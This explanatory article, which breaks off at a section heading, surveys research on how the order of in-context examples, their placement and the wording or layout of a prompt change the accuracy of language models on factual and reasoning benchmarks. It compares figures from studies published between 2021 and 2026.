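# How example order and prompt wording limit prompting methods for factual reliability

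## Prompting methods meant to make answers more factual

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, how to continue any text it is given, called the prompt. People who want such a model to get its facts right often leave the model as it is and change only the prompt. They put worked examples before the question, ask for step-by-step reasoning, have the model check its own answer, or tell it not to guess. But putting the same examples in another order or rephrasing the request can lead the model to give a different name or date, even when the question means the same thing. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. Measurements of how much it weakens each method depend heavily on what counts as a reliable answer.

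### How a model continues a prompt

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A small program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. For a prompt x and an answer that consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

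P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The prompt x appears in every factor, and x is the entire string, including the question, the instructions, the examples, their order and the line breaks between them. Two prompts that differ in any of these are different values of x, even if a person would read them as the same request, and nothing in the formula makes their outputs equal.

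The method of picking tokens also affects the answer. With greedy decoding (a "temperature" setting of zero), the program always takes the most probable token, so an unchanged prompt should give an unchanged answer. At higher temperatures it draws tokens at random, and the answer may vary between runs of the same prompt. Researchers studying wording or example order have to separate that randomness from the effect of the prompt. Multiple-choice tests can avoid it by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) ends each prompt with "Answer:" and takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice.

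The main alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3, reports that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. It also requires paying for the training run and having access to the weights, which companies that sell a model over the internet often withhold. Changing a prompt takes only a text editor. Developers usually edit a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout into which a program inserts each question, so one small edit changes the prompt for every question.

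### Seven methods on one question

The table shows seven prompting methods applied to a question from SimpleQA, a set of short factual test questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The reference answer is Michio Sugeno.

| Method | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Answer this question: who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? |
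| In-context learning | Who wrote *Emma*? Jane Austen. Who painted *Guernica*? Pablo Picasso. Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? |
| Chain-of-thought | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? Let's think step by step. |
| Self-verification | Your answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" was Michio Sugeno. Is that correct? |
| Self-correction | Your answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" was Michio Sugeno. Review it and revise it if necessary. |
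| Verbalised confidence | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? Give your best guess and say, as a percentage, how sure you are. |
| Instruction-based guidance | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? If you are not certain, write "I don't know". |

Zero-shot prompting gives the model only instructions. Brown and colleagues point out that this can be hard even for a person, because a request such as "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" doesn't specify what the table should contain. Chat models handle such requests better than older models did, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a further round of training on people's judgements of the model's answers. Some researchers use the term "zero-shot" more loosely. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call their *TruthfulQA* tests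 zero-shot because the prompt contains no questions from the benchmark, but their default prompt opens with six trivia questions and their answers. In the stricter sense, those six are demonstrations, and an experimenter can change their order.

A demonstration is a worked example, a question with its answer, that comes before the real question. In-context learning means doing a task from such demonstrations without any change to the model's weights. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens it could take in at once, followed by an unanswered question. They called this "few-shot" prompting, or "one-shot" when there was a single demonstration. Whether the model learns anything from demonstrations is open to doubt. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls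 the word "learn" misleading because the demonstrations may only specify a task that the model could already do. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes them as a way to activate knowledge from the original training. That interpretation seems right for factual questions. Demonstrations can show that a bare name is enough or that the model may decline to answer. For example, one of the six demonstrations in the TruthfulQA prompt asks for the square root of a banana and gives "I have no comment" as the answer. But unrelated demonstrations cannot supply a missing fact, so one about who wrote *Emma* does not help the model find the winner of an engineering award.

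Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out reasoning steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with demonstrations that each contain a question, reasoning and an answer. These raised the scores of very large models on maths word problems. In one demonstration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary demonstration would give only the answer, 11, but this one first states that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. A variant without demonstrations adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. In both versions, the steps become part of the text that the model continues, so they affect the probability of the final answer. Many factual questions require little reasoning. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA,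 Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) class 3.7% of the questions as possibly needing reasoning and 7.3% as needing several steps. One multi-step question asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, which requires finding two birth years and subtracting one from the other.

In self-verification, a model answers a question and is then given a new prompt that presents the question and answer and asks whether the answer is right. In self-correction, the model also revises the answer, still without outside information. Schulhoff and colleagues describe several versions. In Self-Refine, the model writes feedback on its draft, uses it to rewrite the draft, and repeats this until it reaches a limit, such as a fixed number of rounds. In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, lists questions that would help check it, answers each of them, and then writes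 a final version. The same weights produce all the text in these loops, though a second pass may bring up a fact that the first one missed. Schulhoff and colleagues classify the plain "is this correct?" prompt as "self-calibration" and use "self-verification" for a technique in which the model scores several candidate solutions by predicting hidden parts of the question.

Verbalised confidence is a probability or rating that a model generates, in words or numbers, when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Its usefulness depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 75% confidence for each of 1,000 answers, about 750 of them are right. But the stated confidence is itself generated text, and changing the prompt can change it even when the answer stays the same.

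Instruction-based guidance is any instruction a user adds about how to answer, such as to be careful, not to guess, or to play the part of an expert. Lin and colleagues wrote a "helpful" prompt of this kind for TruthfulQA. It introduces a Professor Smith, who reads each question literally, avoids common myths and replies "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Schulhoff and colleagues also list role prompting, which assigns the model a persona, and emotion prompting, which adds a line such as "This is important to my career". People combine these methods freely. The Professor Smith prompt follows its instructions with question-and-answer pairs, so both its wording and the order of its examples can be changed.

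### Being right and staying right

Factual reliability can mean answering correctly or giving the same correct answer however a question is worded. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) treat correctness and consistency as separate axes because consistent and inconsistent errors do different kinds of harm. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question spreads a falsehood that asking again will not expose, so the correction has to come from fact-checking or better training data. Errors that appear only under some wordings are easier to catch, but they leave users with contradictory answers and let anyone with an agenda pick the version that suits them. Ganesh and colleagues would treat a right answer that depends on the wording with as much caution as a wrong one. This is sensible for users who cannot tell which wording works, but perhaps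 too strict for a developer who always uses one template and may care only about accuracy under it.

Telling a model to be cautious can reduce the number of false answers without adding any correct ones, because the model can decline to answer. Lin and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful, so they also score informativeness. In SimpleQA, an unattempted question is neither correct nor incorrect.

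Accuracy, the share of questions with a correct answer, is the usual summary. Suppose a model answers ten questions under two wordings that ask for exactly the same information:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Wording B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

Both wordings score seven out of ten, so the accuracy spread (the standard deviation or range of accuracy across equivalent prompts) is zero. Yet the model gets questions 6 and 7 right only under wording A, and questions 8 and 9 right only under wording B. These four changes are flips, meaning changes in the answer to a question when only the example order or prompt wording has changed. Question 10 may be a fifth flip, since the model could have given a different wrong answer under each wording. The model answers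 only five questions correctly under both wordings, so accuracy falls from 70% to 50% for a user who needs answers that stay right when the wording changes.

Two wordings with the same average score can still differ on individual questions. If each wording gets seven answers right, anywhere from none to six answers could change between right and wrong, as long as losses and gains balance. Unequal averages mean that some answers must have changed, at least two if wording B had scored five. Formal measures of answer change, such as the share of questions with at least one change across many prompts, capture differences that the average leaves out.

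### Changes that keep the meaning and changes that do not

A changed answer counts against a model only if the two prompts mean the same thing. Reordering a fixed set of demonstrations keeps the meaning, as does changing the layout, such as writing "Question:" instead of "Q:" or adding a blank line. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question usually keeps it too. A paraphrase also keeps the meaning because it rewords a question to ask for exactly the same information. For example, Lin and colleagues pair "How long is a goldfish's memory?" with "How long does a goldfish remember something?".

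Other edits add information. Wei and colleagues' rules for SimpleQA excluded the question of where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. Asking "which city" removes the ambiguity, so a model that changes its answer after that edit is responding to a narrower question. A hint or a new demonstration on a related subject also adds information. Edits can also add pressure, for instance when the user suggests an answer, stresses how much depends on the reply, or allows the model to abstain. A changed answer may then be what the user wanted. Most of the seven methods alter the request in these ways, so comparing one method with another is different from varying the order or wording within a single method.

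In experiments, it is hard to reword a question without changing its meaning. Lin and colleagues produced their paraphrases with a language model, then filtered and edited them to preserve the meaning. Even so, one pair consists of "How can you invest and guarantee that you'll beat inflation?" and "Which investments are sure to outperform the rate of inflation?", and "which" calls for a list of assets more strongly than "how" does. Ganesh and colleagues, who also used automatic paraphrases on some benchmarks, acknowledge that they did not explicitly check them for equivalence. Some of what looks like sensitivity to wording may be a reasonable response to a slightly different question. Reordering demonstrations avoids this problem because every word stays the same.

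However, a fixed set of n demonstrations can be arranged in many orders, n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 in total.

| Demonstrations | Orderings |
|---|---|
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 |
| 8 | 40,320 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 |

Running the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA under every ordering of eight demonstrations would require more than 174 million answers, and a second template would double that. Experimenters therefore test a sample of orderings. Their choice of statistic then matters, because the range between the best and worst orderings can widen but never narrow as they try more of them, while the standard deviation has no such tendency.

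### The benchmarks

Seven benchmarks recur in this field, and they differ in how much they test recall of facts and how much they test reasoning.

- **SimpleQA** has 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, and an LLM judge (a language model that compares each answer with the reference answer) marks responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted.
- **TruthfulQA** has 817 questions in 38 categories, from health to conspiracies, which Lin and colleagues wrote to draw out false answers that echo common misconceptions.
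- **Med-HALT**, which Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023), in *Med-HALT*, built from medical examinations in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States, adds twists such as replacing the correct option with "None of the above", and also tests recall of article titles and links from the PubMed database.
- **MMLU**, the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, including law, history and medicine, with five fixed demonstrations for each subject.
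- **GPQA**, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to defeat a web search, and a harder subset of 198 called Diamond.
- **GSM8K**, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 school-level word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
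- **MATH**, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty.

GSM8K and MATH contain almost nothing that a model could look up. Researchers developed and tested much of chain-of-thought prompting on problems of this kind, but a method that makes calculations more reliable may not make the recall of dates more reliable. Results on older benchmarks also call for caution. By 2025, Haas and colleagues regarded TruthfulQA as saturated, meaning that modern models score too well on it for the results to distinguish the leading ones.

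## How the order of examples changes accuracy

In 2021, two research groups found that reordering four examples in a prompt could move a model from chance accuracy to near the best result known at the time. A larger study in 2025 found a typical effect of about two percentage points. The gap between these findings is partly a real difference in the size of the effect and partly a result of comparing the extremes reported in 2021 with the average reported in 2025.

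### The 2021 experiments

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences to be labeled positive or negative, where guessing would be right about half the time. They drew ten random sets of four demonstrations and tested all 24 orderings of each set on a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights. Reordering alone could take accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Order mattered at least as much as the choice of demonstrations. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 demonstrations and in some larger models, but those tests changed which demonstrations were used, so they do not isolate the effect of order.

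Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of example order in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. They took four SST-2 examples, two positive and two negative, and tested all 24 orderings on four sizes of GPT-2 (0.1B to 1.5B) and several of GPT-3 (2.7B to 175B). Some orderings scored above 85% and others about 50%. With a good ordering, the 1.5B model passed 90%, comparable to models fine-tuned on more than 60,000 labelled sentences. Fine-tuning accuracy also varies with the random starting weights, but typically with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

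Accuracy varied less in larger models, though not on every task. When Lu and colleagues extended the test to eleven classification datasets, the standard deviation on SST-2 was 10.7 points for the 2.7B model and 0.6 for the 175B model. On Subj, where the model has to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, the 175B model's standard deviation was still 7.3. These figures isolate the effect of order less well than the 24-ordering experiment, because they also cover different sets of demonstrations. Because of cost, Lu and colleagues ran the 175B model on only two sets, with twelve orderings each.

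Lu and colleagues tested GPT-2 models on up to 24 sampled orderings for each number of demonstrations. Adding demonstrations raised accuracy, but the variance across orderings stayed high and sometimes grew. They concluded that order sensitivity is probably a fundamental feature of in-context learning. That was a broad conclusion to draw from GPT-2, and later work with longer prompts only partly supports it. Most of the failing orderings led the model to give nearly every sentence the same label, and knowing which ordering worked well for one model did not help predict which would work well for another.

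Both groups worked mainly on classification, where the model chooses from a short list of labels. Their closest test of factual recall was LAMA, a set of statements with the last word missing, such as "Obama was born in". Zhao and colleagues found that after four demonstrations, GPT-3 repeated the answer from the last one 16.1 percentage points more often than it should have, compared with 8.5 points for the first. An answer near the end of the demonstrations was therefore more likely to be repeated as a wrong answer to the next question.

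*Hint-enhanced In-Context Learning wakes Large Language Models up for knowledge-intensive tasks* (2023) tested the effect of order on factual questions more directly. It used gpt-3.5-turbo and questions from Natural Questions, with five demonstrations chosen for their similarity to each question. Placing the most similar demonstration directly before the question gave the best score, and the reverse order gave the worst.

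### Order compared with selection

Most later research on demonstrations focused on which ones to include. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether that focus was right. For each dataset, they built ten sets of demonstrations and put each set into ten random orderings. They scored all 100 prompts on 500 test questions, using fourteen open models with 0.5B to 27B parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They left out the full-size GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models because of the cost.

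To apply the same ordering to different sets of demonstrations, Li and colleagues first sorted each set. They sorted demonstrations for classification tasks by label and then alphabetically, and those for tasks with free-form answers alphabetically. An ordering is then a fixed shuffle of the sorted list, such as one that starts with the fifth, first and eighth demonstrations.

The results form a grid. Let aᵢⱼ be the accuracy with set i in ordering j, with m sets and p orderings (here both are ten), and let SD stand for the standard deviation. Then

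order sensitivity = (1/m) · Σᵢ SD(aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂, …, aᵢₚ)

selection sensitivity = (1/p) · Σⱼ SD(a₁ⱼ, a₂ⱼ, …, aₘⱼ)

Order sensitivity is how much accuracy varies across orderings of the same set of demonstrations, averaged over sets. Selection sensitivity is how much accuracy varies when the demonstrations change but the ordering stays fixed. Averaged over all models and datasets, order sensitivity was 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity was 2.25. The table gives the averages by dataset, in percentage points, along with GPT-5-nano's order sensitivity.

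| Dataset | Task | Demonstrations | Order | Selection | Order, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 news topics | 8 | 2.73 | 2.75 | 3.79 |
| DBPedia | 14 kinds of entity | 28 | 2.68 | 3.08 | 6.13 |
| NYT Topics | 9 news topics | 18 | 2.29 | 2.23 | 1.29 |
| NYT Locations | 10 places | 20 | 1.89 | 2.16 | 0.92 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 8 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 1.09 |
| MATH | competition problems | 8 | 1.68 | 2.23 | 2.18 |
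| GSM8K | word problems | 8 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0.98 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the order of examples can matter as much as their selection. Their results support this for people deciding where to spend effort on a prompt, but don't quite show that order and selection are separate influences of equal size. Some accuracy differences come from a particular combination of set and ordering, such as when ordering 3 works well only with set 7. These differences enter the formulas for both sensitivities. If they make up most of the variation, the two sensitivities will be nearly equal even if no set or ordering is better than another on average.

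Order sensitivity ranged from 1.15 points for Gemma-2 9B to 3.62 for a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output). In the Qwen2.5 family, it fell with size, from 2.23 points at 0.5B to 1.19 at 7B. The Llama 3 family did not follow this pattern. Its 8B model was the most sensitive of the three, at 2.77 points, mostly because of DBPedia, where its order sensitivity was 8.8 points. In a further experiment with 128 orderings, that model averaged 32.6% on DBPedia and reached 64.3% with the best ordering. Very large order effects therefore still occur in newer models, for particular pairs of model and dataset.

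GPT-5-nano was one of two models for which order mattered more than selection (2.34 points against 1.98). Li and colleagues say it appears to be the most order-sensitive model. It did have the highest ratio of order sensitivity to selection sensitivity, but three of the open models had higher order sensitivity. Without AG News and DBPedia, GPT-5-nano's average order sensitivity would fall to about 1.3 points. On MMLU, the dataset that comes closest to testing factual knowledge, fourteen of the fifteen models had an order sensitivity below two points. The exception was Gemma-3 27B, the largest open model, at 5.3.

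### Two points and thirty-nine points

If accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of two points means that the best and worst of ten orderings will usually be about six points apart, and the best and worst of 24 about eight. The 39-point gap that Zhao and colleagues found among 24 orderings therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about ten, close to the 10.7 that Lu and colleagues report for the same model and dataset. By this measure, the effect in 2021 was about five times as large as the 2025 average, but the 39-point gap comes from one striking case, while the two-point figure averages over fifteen models and seven datasets.

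A six-point gap between a lucky and an unlucky ordering could still reverse a developer's comparison of two prompting methods, but some of that gap may be chance. Suppose that switching orderings changes whether the answer is right on a share d of N test questions, and that each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Neither ordering is better in general, but their scores will usually differ because gains and losses rarely cancel exactly. The resulting standard deviation across orderings is about √(d/2N), which is one percentage point when N = 500 and d = 10%. The order sensitivities of about one point on MMLU and GSM8K could therefore arise even if no ordering is reliably better than another. An average sensitivity of two points would require d to be about 40% for the same N.

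Differences between the models account for part of the fall since 2021. On AG News, which both studies use, Lu and colleagues report standard deviations between 7.3 and 11.9 points for the GPT-2 models, 4.8 for GPT-3 2.7B and 1.7 for GPT-3 175B. The average in the 2025 study was 2.7, so GPT-3 175B, the strongest model of 2021, was already in the modern range on this task.

The task also matters. A model that drifts towards "positive" on SST-2 can get up to half the answers wrong, because it mislabels negative sentences. GSM8K answers are numbers that the model has to work out, so there is no label to drift towards. The number of demonstrations differed too. Lu and colleagues mostly used four, while Li and colleagues used at least eight, with two per label in the classification tasks. None of these studies varies one factor while holding the others fixed, so how much each one contributes is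 unknown. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) sampled many combinations of number, selection and order, and found that published advice on how many demonstrations to use does not always hold for other sets and orderings.

Some recent experiments found hardly any effect. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), which covers text classification and linear regression, reshuffling the demonstrations changed the model's loss (a measure of error) by a standard deviation of about 11% of its mean. In *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), randomly shuffling eight demonstration images gave nearly the same results as using a learned order. By contrast, *OptiSeq* (2025) shows one request that asked a Llama 3 8B model for a sequence of software commands. Of the six possible orders of three demonstrations,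 three produced the right sequence and three produced a wrong one. A single request cannot establish an effect on accuracy, but this one shows that order can determine whether a user gets a correct answer.

### Dozens or hundreds of demonstrations

Newer models can take in far more text than GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, enough for hundreds of demonstrations. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) shuffled the demonstrations for five classification datasets, with between 6 and 151 labels each, and measured the share of predicted labels that changed. On every dataset, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many labels as shuffling ten did. At least for classification and random shuffles, this goes against Lu and colleagues' view that the number of demonstrations makes little difference to how much order matters.

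*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) compared three ways of ordering many demonstrations: random, most similar to the question first, and most similar last. Averaged over Google's Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning scores were 65.0%, 64.1% and 64.8% respectively, and differences in classification, translation and summarisation were equally small. By contrast, gpt-3.5-turbo had been sensitive to this choice when given five demonstrations. However, these results show only that no rule is better on average. Two random orderings could still produce different scores, and the reasoning scores did vary between runs, with a standard deviation of more than two points.

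Order has a different effect when the demonstrations contain worked reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five random orderings with up to 128 demonstrations. They report that the spread in accuracy stayed low for classification but grew with the number of demonstrations for mathematics and for questions about detective stories. They then repeated the mathematics tests with new demonstrations. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy from that repeat, in percentage points. The geometry prompts stop at 90 demonstrations.

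| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The spread rises steadily only for Qwen2.5-14B. For Qwen3-14B it ends slightly below where it started, and for Llama-3.1-8B it peaks at 32 demonstrations. A standard deviation estimated from five orderings can easily be off by a third, so a difference such as 0.8 versus 1.1 means little. It is safer to conclude that extra demonstrations do not reduce the spread on these mathematical tasks than that they increase it.

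Sorting the demonstrations by label is much more harmful than the random or similarity-based orderings in these results, and the harm grows with the number of demonstrations. With few demonstrations per label, sorted and random lists look much alike. But when Bertsch and colleagues gave a long-context version of Llama 2 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150, a dataset of user requests with 151 labels, sorting them lowered accuracy by 25.7 percentage points. *LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in stronger models, using 123 demonstrations from TacRED, where the task is to name the relation between two entities in a sentence. There were three demonstrations for each of 41 relations. Grouping them by relation lowered the performance of GPT-4-turbo by 20.3% and that of Gemini 1.5 Pro by 22.3%, but that of the much smaller ChatGLM3-6B by only 3.3%.

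Random shuffles almost never produce a fully sorted list, so an experimenter who samples orderings will miss this case, even though a developer who copies examples from a spreadsheet sorted by category will create it.

### Moving the whole block of demonstrations

The whole block of demonstrations can also move while their order stays the same. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) placed the same block of five demonstrations at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user's message. At the end of the user's message, the demonstrations come after the question. They tested ten open models, up to 72B parameters, on eight tasks.

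Demonstrations generally worked best early in the prompt. Averaged over the models, placing the block of demonstrations at the start of the system prompt improved most on zero-shot prompting on all four multiple-choice and classification datasets compared, including MMLU. Placing it after the question did worst on most tasks, and on question answering it changed more than 30% of the predictions without making them more accurate. Larger models were generally less affected. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed fewer than 10% of predictions for Llama 3 70B and more than 20% for Llama 3 3B. The best position varied by model, though. Llama 3 70B did better on GSM8K with the demonstrations after the question.

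The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Cobbina and Zhou variously give the largest change in accuracy as 6, 20 and 50 points, and do not reconcile the figures. They also count changed predictions differently depending on the task. For multiple-choice questions, they count changed answers. For free-form text, they count any case where the overlap with the reference answer shifts by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a harmless change of phrasing can cause. The rates of nearly 100% that they report for summaries are therefore weak evidence of factual errors. Moving the demonstrations after the question also changes the structure of the prompt more than reordering them does, since five solved examples then separate the question from the model's answer.

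### Many items in one prompt

People also give models long lists of items to judge, such as product reviews, and ask for one overall answer. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, tested whether the order of such a list affects the result. The items come without answers, so they are not demonstrations. Each prompt contained 2,000 items, 1,100 with one label and 900 with the other, and the model had to say which label was more common. In one task the items were sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and in another they were arithmetic problems with odd or even answers.

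Chen and colleagues kept only items that two current models had each labelled correctly on their own. They calculate that a model that labels 90% of the items correctly, with independent errors, would get the majority wrong about once in a billion attempts. They arranged each list in one random order and six structured orders, for example with all the majority items at the start, in the middle or at the end.

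The order of the examples had a very large effect on accuracy in all fifteen models. The gap between the best and worst order was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70 for GPT-5.4 nano and about 91 for Gemma 4 26B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 usually reached their length limit before answering, so their gaps are based on very few answers. Models did best when the majority items came first, and more than half did worst when those items were in the middle. In models that show their reasoning, the reasoning often mentioned less than a quarter of the items, mostly early ones, which may explain why order mattered.

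These gaps are ranges between extreme, deliberately lopsided arrangements, so they are not comparable with the two-point spread for demonstrations. Each structured arrangement also had only ten prompts per sample of items, so one changed answer moves the score by ten points for a model that always answers. But gaps of 40 points or more are too large and too consistent across models to be explained by that. Putting the majority first still helped in lists of only 100 items, and instructing models to process every item did not reliably remove the advantage. A list of reviews sorted by star rating would have this kind of structure.

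## How rewording a prompt changes average accuracy

Rewording an instruction or changing its punctuation can move benchmark scores even more than reordering demonstrations. In the best-known result, from 2023, changing only the prompt's layout shifted a model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. Later experiments traced much of this effect to scoring programs that marked right answers wrong when a new prompt altered the form of the reply. When answers are scored by meaning, the average accuracy of recent chat models usually moves by only a point or two.

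### The large swings of 2023 and 2024

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and changed only the layout of prompts: capitalization, spacing, line breaks, option numbering and the marks between a field name such as "Passage" and its text. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten layouts and measured the accuracy gap between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 points, and Llama 2 13B had a 76-point gap. A wider search over 320 layouts found gaps of up to 88 points for Llama 2 70B and 56 points for GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5's median gap was only 6.4 points.

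One task is to say whether a short passage contains a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Llama 2 7B scored 4.3% when the field names read "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model probably gave one rare label nearly every time, much as Lu and colleagues saw with bad orderings. Layout also affected which model scored higher. When Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout 14% of the time.

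In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write thousands of paraphrases of task instructions, removed the faulty ones by hand, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. Falcon-7B's accuracy fell from 81% to 19% when "Write a word that does not contain the letter" became "Write a word that does not have the letter". GPT-3.5's accuracy on a question about which of two words is longer rose from 4% to 70% when the words were put in quotation marks. On one reasoning task, T0pp ranked first of eleven models under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

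Mizrahi and colleagues chose these pairs because the differences were large, and some of the accuracies come from few prompts. Every accuracy they list for the missing-letter task is a multiple of 1/26, which suggests one prompt for each letter of the alphabet. The standard error of such a score is up to ten points, so chance could explain some of the differences of about 20 points in the same list, but not a fall of 62. The tasks whose accuracy changes most are word puzzles, which need little factual knowledge.

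### Synonyms and sentence structure in newer models

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes in vocabulary or grammar affect scores more. They ran 23 models, from 0.3B to 235B parameters, on MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. SQuAD contains questions whose answers appear word for word in a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA contains open-ended clinical questions with replies scored against medical guidelines. They used a Llama 3.3 model to produce two new versions of each benchmark, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

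The table gives the average drop in score and Kendall's τ, which compares the models' rankings before and after the change and equals 1 if they are the same.

| Benchmark and measure | Drop, synonyms | Drop, structure | τ, synonyms | τ, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy (%) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD, word overlap (%) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

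Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract knowledge of language. The MMLU figure for synonyms probably overstates this, because some of the substitutions changed what the question tests. In their example about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is not the established name of Maslow's theory, even though the prompt had told the rewriting model to preserve technical terms. The stable ranking fits this explanation, since questions that became harder for every model would lower all the scores but change the order little. Models may also have seen the original MMLU questions in training, which would favour the original wording. The 1.64-point drop for sentence structure is a better guide to the effect of a true paraphrase.

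The study also reports that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words (the correlation between model size and accuracy loss was 0.84). Much of this may be a floor effect, because a model that already scores close to the 25% expected from guessing has little accuracy to lose. The 1B version of Llama 3.2, for example, started at 25.7% and fell by only 0.9 points. The 18 models that started above 60% all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points.

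Freer paraphrases lowered accuracy less in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o reworded questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA, in three ways, and the paper reports the drop for whichever way lowered accuracy most. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 1.2 for six open models, but 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrase may be easier to follow than the original, so these figures could understate the effect of rewording by people. Typos and spacing errors lowered every model's accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.4 points.

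Changing the layout by adding extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt still lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 21.6 points, compared with 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5. A single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two nearly tied models.

### How scoring can mark a right answer wrong

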